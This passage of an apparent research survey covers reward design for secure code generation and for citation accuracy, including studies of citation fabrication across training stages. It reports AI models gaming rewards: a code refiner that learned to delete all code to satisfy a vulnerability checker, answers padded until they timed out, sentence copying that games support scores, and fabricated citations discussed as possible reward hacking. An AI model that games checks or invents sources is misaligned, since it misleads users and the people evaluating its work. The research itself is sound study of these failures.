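| ProSec (preference training) | 48.3% | 37.2 | 20.5 | 59.5% |
| SecCoderX (GRPO) | 54.0% | 56.3 | 35.8 | 82.7% |

SecCoderX improved the combined score by about 10%, and no other method improved it. Most of the gain depended on the detector, since the score fell to 33.2 without its verdict in the reward. But the methods also used different training data, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than SFT or preference training in general.

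The improvement was smaller on CWEval, which uses tests to check whether code works, than on CyberSecEval, which has no unit tests and for which Gemini 2.5 Flash judged function. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 32.0 to 37.3 on CyberSecEval, while its combined score on CWEval rose from 32.9 to 34.3. The combined CWEval score also rose from 30.4 to 34.3 for the 3-billion-parameter version, but fell from 19.0 to 18.1 for CodeLlama-7B.

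The starting checkpoint also affects how a method changes coding performance. SafeCoder lowered the Qwen model's HumanEval+ score by almost 18 points but raised CodeLlama's from 26.0% to 34.9%. SafeCoder's training includes general coding examples, which may help a weak model but hurt a strong one. Results for ProSec also conflict. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it slightly increased the share of working, secure programs on CWEval.

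### Partial credit in SecureCodeRL

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) runs the generated code during training. The reward is 0.6 times a function score plus 0.4 times a security score from Bandit. A program earns a function score of 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. It earns up to 0.4 more in proportion to the share of tests it passes.

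The weights can give incorrect code a higher score than correct code. A program that prints the wrong answer and has no security findings receives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, while a correct program with the lowest security score receives 0.6.

The evidence so far comes from a pilot that tested each version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts. The best version produced valid Python for 12 prompts, compared with 9 after SFT. It was also the only version whose code passed any tests, and it did so on just one prompt. Bandit found no issues in any output, including those from the SFT baseline, so the pilot provides no evidence that the security reward works.

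### A safety specification and a trained refiner

Another approach uses one model to draft code and a second to repair it. *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, by Naik, Xie and colleagues, describes such a system, built for the 2025 Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which university teams tried to make other teams' coding assistants produce vulnerable or malicious code. PurpCode's developers also competed.

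The drafting model learned from reasoning based on a written safety specification, which covered malicious requests and secure coding. The refiner then reads each finished block of code, lists its vulnerabilities and rewrites it. Because it reads the whole program, it can take later lines into account when it repairs an earlier one. It learned the task through SFT on 35,000 examples, 3,000 of which contained secure code that needed no change.

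The developers next trained the refiner with GRPO, using CodeGuru's verdict as the reward, and the refiner soon learned to delete all the code. Scoring each repair by its similarity to a reference repair stopped this but also stalled learning, because a flaw can have many valid repairs. The developers then used a model judge to score how thorough each repair was and whether it preserved the code's behavior. The refiner's answers grew so long that some never finished, so the developers added length limits to the reward.

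CodeGuru detected no remaining flaws in 46% of vulnerable programs from the third tournament after the SFT-trained refiner revised them, and in 85% after the GRPO-trained refiner did. On a separate set of coding problems, the SFT version broke some working solutions and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the GRPO version did not lower it. CodeGuru provided both the training reward and the final evaluation, so flaws its rules don't cover could remain.

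In the second tournament, the complete system withstood 86.6% of attacks, counting both malicious help and vulnerable code as failures. It resisted 98.5% of attempts to obtain malicious help and produced no detected vulnerabilities in 88.1% of conversations. In the third tournament, the share of conversations without detected vulnerabilities rose slightly to 89%, but the overall rate fell to 75.0%, mainly because the refiner's long programs pushed many responses past the time limit, and about 13% of sessions failed.

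## Citation accuracy

What a checker needs in order to verify citations depends on the constraint.

| Constraint | Example of a violation | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | A paper with an invented title | An index of publications |
| Its details are right | A real paper with invented co-authors | The publisher's record |
| It supports the claim | A real trial cited for an outcome it didn't measure | The text of the source and a judge to compare it with the claim |
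| Every factual claim has a citation | A statistic without a source | A judge that recognises factual claims |

Developers mostly use the last constraint when they supply the documents, because the model then has something to cite for each claim.

Language models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Topaz and colleagues examined 7,581 model-written references with a real title and an identifier that led to the right paper. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%. But among those that named individual authors, the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the models usually gave the correct first author and invented the others.

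Studies differ on when an incorrect reference counts as a fabrication rather than a real source with wrong details. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a reference to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, that has the correct identifier but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter counts this as a fabrication. Topaz and colleagues ignore the listed authors when deciding whether a paper exists, so they count a correct title with invented authors as a real paper with wrong details. Naboulsi counts a wrong year or venue as a wrong detail, but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication. Two studies could therefore report different fabrication rates for the same references.

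### When the lookup is wrong

İlter's paper corrects İlter's own earlier audit, which reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. The software for that audit had read the references from PDF files and often garbled the identifiers. For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, searched several databases and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. Only 13 of 9,012 checkable references were fabricated, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

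The first audit also missed fabrications. It extracted no references from 16 papers, and three of those papers contained nine of the 13 fabrications. Without the manual review, the new automated search also detected fabrications poorly. It flagged 49 references as missing or mismatched, but only five of those were fabricated. The other eight fabrications resembled real papers closely enough to count as partial matches. If a developer used this search as a reward, it would mostly penalize references that were not fabricated and would miss most of the fabricated ones.

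Academic indexes don't include US court decisions, so Naboulsi looks those up in a legal database and records a case without a match as unverifiable. On 50 citations that Naboulsi labelled by hand, lookups alone agreed with the labels only 46% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% when a language model searched the web for the citations the lookups hadn't confirmed. But 88% of the sample was real, so always answering "real" would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150 citations, the combined system caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

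### Fabrication at each stage of training

Naboulsi used the combined system to study whether post-training makes fabrication more common, and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third had a well-known source, a third had an obscure one, and a third had no correct source.

Twelve checkpoints answered the questions without search. They were the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. The final stage for the Tülu models was RLVR. Each checkpoint answered every question with four prompts:

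- the question alone;
- a request for at least two academic citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing;
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as a violation if it contained at least one fabricated citation. Naboulsi also planned to count citations of real works that didn't support the claim, but the judge never returned that verdict, so the results concern only whether the cited sources exist.

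On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabrication rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones. The table shows at which stages the rise occurred, using odds ratios that compare each stage with the base models. The odds of fabrication are the share of answers with a fabrication divided by the share without one. If 5% of a base model's answers contain a fabrication, an odds ratio of 10 means that about 34% do after training.

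| Stage | Answers with any citation (average of three families) | Odds ratio for fabrication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 1 |
| SFT | 61% | 10.0 (5.5 to 18.4) |
| DPO | 80% | 17.1 (9.3 to 31.4) |
| RLVR or final release | 80% | 17.0 (9.3 to 31.2) |

Most of the rise in fabrication came with SFT, and the results after DPO and RLVR were almost identical. The share of answers with any citation followed the same pattern. The base models cited something in only 5% to 21% of answers across families, which left few opportunities for fabrication. Tülu 3's RLVR rewarded correct maths and meeting format constraints, not citing real sources, so there was no direct reason to expect less fabrication.

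The absolute rates are less certain than the differences between training stages. Partway through the study, the share of citations that the judge labeled fabricated rose from 37% to 50%, although the citations were of much the same kind. Naboulsi found no sign that this shift differed between stages. One person supplied all the human labels.

### What happens when the user asks for citations

Asking for citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models, mainly because the base models largely stopped citing anything. Each model's weights were the same for every prompt, so the prompt alone caused these changes.

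Answer length explains only part of the increase. When the prompt asked post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, about 45% of answers contained a fabrication, 28 percentage points lower than when it asked for citations. The number of citations matters more. Across all twelve checkpoints, asking for citations raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 per answer, and each extra citation is another chance for a fabrication.

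The increase also depends on how the system checks citations. Naboulsi's original plan accepted every citation that the lookups confirmed, but only 12 of 20 such citations checked by hand were real. The figures above include a second check of 6,852 of these citations. Without the second check, the request still raised the rate in post-trained models by a large amount, from 31.7% to 57.2%.

### A failed prediction and a larger sample

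Naboulsi asked whether fabricating citations is a form of reward hacking, in which models learn to cite because evaluators reward answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi predicted that, if so, post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure works, which are real sources that the model is unlikely to remember.

The odds of fabrication rose about as fast for obscure works as for well-known ones. The ratio between the two increases was 1.09 per training stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21), where 1 means no difference. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this was weak evidence against the prediction that the rates would differ.

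Naboulsi then added Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-72B, bringing the total to fifteen checkpoints. This raised the chance of detecting the effect to 83%, but the ratio fell to 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction. On obscure works, fabrication still rose with training, from 8.1% to 44.8%. Asking for citations had nearly the same effect on post-trained models as before, raising their rate from 35.2% to 74.9%.

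When the prompt requested citations, the Qwen base model's fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, while the rates of the other three base models fell. Naboulsi doesn't know why. One possibility is that the Qwen model's pretraining included instructions with answers, as Olmo 3's midtraining did, but the study did not test this.

### Reward hacking or instruction following

Some evidence is consistent with reward hacking. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on features such as the number of citations and whether author names looked plausible, but gave it no information about which citations were real. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answer above the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, so the higher scores were almost entirely due to having more citations. Search Arena's users also tended to prefer answers with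 more citations, so human votes could plausibly reward the same behaviour.

Instruction following could explain the results equally well. A post-trained model asked for two sources tends to give two, and without search it may have to invent them, even if no reward ever favoured citations. Most of the rise also came with SFT, which uses no reward. However, the SFT examples may have come from models trained on human preferences, so rewards could still have had an indirect effect.

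Separating the two explanations would require training the same checkpoint with and without a reward for citations. Naboulsi compared released models and did not change any reward, so the study can't show what caused the rise.

### Why base models can also do worst

In other experiments, such as Ball's comparison of training methods, the untrained or least trained model has the highest rate of citation violations. This doesn't contradict Naboulsi's result, because Ball requires a citation for every factual claim and counts a missing one as a violation, whereas Naboulsi counts an answer without citations as clean.

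Suppose a model includes citations in 15 of 100 answers before training, and five of those 15 contain a fabrication. After training, it includes citations in 80 answers, and 40 of those contain a fabrication.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated citation | 5% | 40% |
| Answers without a citation, or with a fabricated one | 90% | 60% |
| Share of citing answers with a fabrication | 33% | 50% |

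Training made the model worse by the first and third measures but better by the second. The tasks also differ, because Ball's model cited supplied passages and Naboulsi's models had to cite from memory.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

None of the training in Naboulsi's study is known to have checked whether sources were real. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes training that does check citations. The model is a research agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer that cites the passages it found. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, then applied GRPO.

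Most of the GRPO reward came from question-specific criteria that a model wrote and updated during training. A separate citation reward combined two measures:

citation reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V.

V is the share of cited identifiers that belong to passages the model actually retrieved. It is 0 if the answer cites nothing. F is the average over all the claims in the answer of

f = 2rp / (r + p),

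where r measures support and p measures relevance, and f is 0 if both are 0. For a claim with a citation, a model judge sets r to 1 if the source fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly supports it and 0 if it doesn't, and sets p to 1 if the source is relevant and 0 if not. For a claim without a citation, p is 1, and r is 1 if the claim doesn't need a source and 0 if it does.

Suppose an answer makes four claims. One has full support (f = 1), and one has partial support from a relevant source (f = 0.67). A third needs a citation but has none (f = 0), and the fourth doesn't need one (f = 1). F is then 0.67. If both cited identifiers are real, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the model attached a third, invented identifier to one claim without changing the judge's verdicts, V would fall to 0.67 and the reward to 0.67.

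This reward covers three of the four constraints: existence, support and the presence of citations where they are needed. It therefore discourages the model from citing nothing to avoid errors. It doesn't check whether a retrieved passage is accurate. The model can also score well with little effort by copying sentences word for word, because the source fully supports them. Shao and colleagues give such copying as an example of what the criteria updated during training can penalise.

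Citation quality improved at each stage on a test with questions about scientific literature. Precision measures how relevant the citations are, and recall measures how well they support the claims.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After SFT | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |

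OpenAI Deep Research, a much more expensive system, scored 77.4 for precision and 43.1 for recall. The improvement probably wasn't specific to the training judge, because the judge was GPT-4.1-mini in training and Gemini 2.5 Flash in this test.

The contribution of the citation reward is less clear. Shao and colleagues continued training from the step-650 checkpoint to step 1,300 with and without this reward. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. They conclude that the other criteria produced most of the gains. But both versions had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, and the comparison covers overall scores rather than citation precision and recall. It shows that removing the reward after step 650 did not lower the average score, but it does not test whether the reward was needed earlier in training.

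*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in a similar agent. It instructs the judge to count a claim as fully supported if the source contains most of its information, and as partially supported even if a small part contradicts the source. This kind of check could therefore be lenient enough to give credit to a claim with one wrong number.

### Training a model to find the right paper

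*ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo et al., 2026) trains a model for a narrower task, which is to identify the paper cited in a scientific passage after that citation has been removed. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and can only select a paper it has retrieved, so it can't invent one.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 350 passages, with eight attempts at each. An attempt earned 1 if the model selected the author's paper and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on 299 passages from later publications rose from 49.4% to 59.8%, an improvement of 10.4 points (95% credible interval 6.4 to 14.5). Accuracy on passages from biomedicine, a field absent from this training, rose from 42.9% to 54.1%.

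Most of the gain came from better search. The right paper appeared in the search results for 58.6% of passages before training and 68.1% after. When the paper did appear, the model selected it 84.2% of the time before training and 87.7% after. If only search had improved, accuracy would have reached about 57%.

Choi and colleagues did not compare GRPO with SFT on successful searches, so another kind of training might have worked as well. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without this training, reached 72.0%. The test also excluded hard-to-find papers, because the researchers kept only passages for which a simple search could retrieve the right paper.

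The reward measures whether the model cites the same paper as the author, not whether that paper supports the passage. A model therefore gets no reward for finding a better paper when the author cited the wrong one, or for choosing a different paper when several would be suitable.

### Rewarding a model for declining

Without search, a model often can't provide a real source, and the best response is to say so. Prompting can encourage this. When Naboulsi wrote in the prompt that uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with a citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%.

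A reward can also encourage a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. One simple version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is 2p − 1, so declining is better when p is below 50%.

*KARL* (2026) shows that this reward can fail when combined with GRPO. If the model answers wrongly in six of eight attempts and declines in the other two, GRPO's rescaling gives those two the same large advantage whether declining earns 0 or −0.9. Groups without correct answers therefore push the model strongly towards declining, even on questions it could learn to answer. Once it declines every time, the groups give no signal and learning stops.

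*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a paper on search agents, proposes setting a separate reward for declining each question. Before scaling, this reward is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering correctly, so it is 0.2 for a question the model would get right 80% of the time and 0.9 for one it would get right 10% of the time. A further penalty, recalculated for each batch, keeps the model from declining everything.

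*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for saying "I don't know" on several models and datasets. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments used questions with known answers, including maths problems, so they are only indirect evidence about citations.

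To decline selectively, a model needs some internal signal of which citations are likely to be false. Naboulsi found one in Tülu 3 8B using a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The classifier ranked a fabricated citation as more suspicious than a real one 88.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Training could perhaps use the citation signal, but Naboulsi did not try to change the model's behaviour.

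### Current rates with and without search

In April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues asked 26 models without search to supply a missing reference in biomedical passages. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral. The combined rate for the five models first released in 2026 was 35.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

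Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate across all requests, largely because it declined 52.1% of them. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of its responses but declined fewer than 3% of requests, so its references were more likely to be real. A user who wants as few false references as possible might prefer Opus 4.8, but one who needs a reference for every passage would do better with Sonnet 4.5.

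The ranking changes again when every bibliographic detail must be correct. Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 identified real papers with working identifiers in 76.6% and 77.6% of responses, respectively. But Sonnet 4.5 got all the details right in only 19.9% of responses, compared with 54.6% for Opus 4.6, the highest share for any model. GPT-5.5 reached 48.1%.

Search reduces reliance on memory but doesn't eliminate false citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-enabled models on one benchmark and three on another. Models had invented 3% to 13% of the addresses, and 5% to 18% did not work, partly because some real pages had disappeared. Deep research agents had the highest rates of invented addresses. These figures are percentages of web addresses, whereas Topaz and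 colleagues counted responses to requests for a paper, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the effect of search.

When models could check their links with a separate tool and correct them, the share of broken links fell below 1%. A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether models with search also get the details right. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references in BibTeX, a standard format. Only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The models fabricated 1.8% of the individual details and more often left details out.

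The models seemed to rely on memory even when search was available. They got 92.7% of details right for widely cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% right on the recent papers, GPT-5 got 56.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 54.7%.

Rao and Callison-Burch then retrieved the official record for each paper and had the models revise their references to match it. The share of entirely correct references rose to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct details became wrong. When the models instead searched for and used the official records in a single step, 4.8% of correct details became wrong. Revising the references in a separate step therefore worked better, and it required no training.
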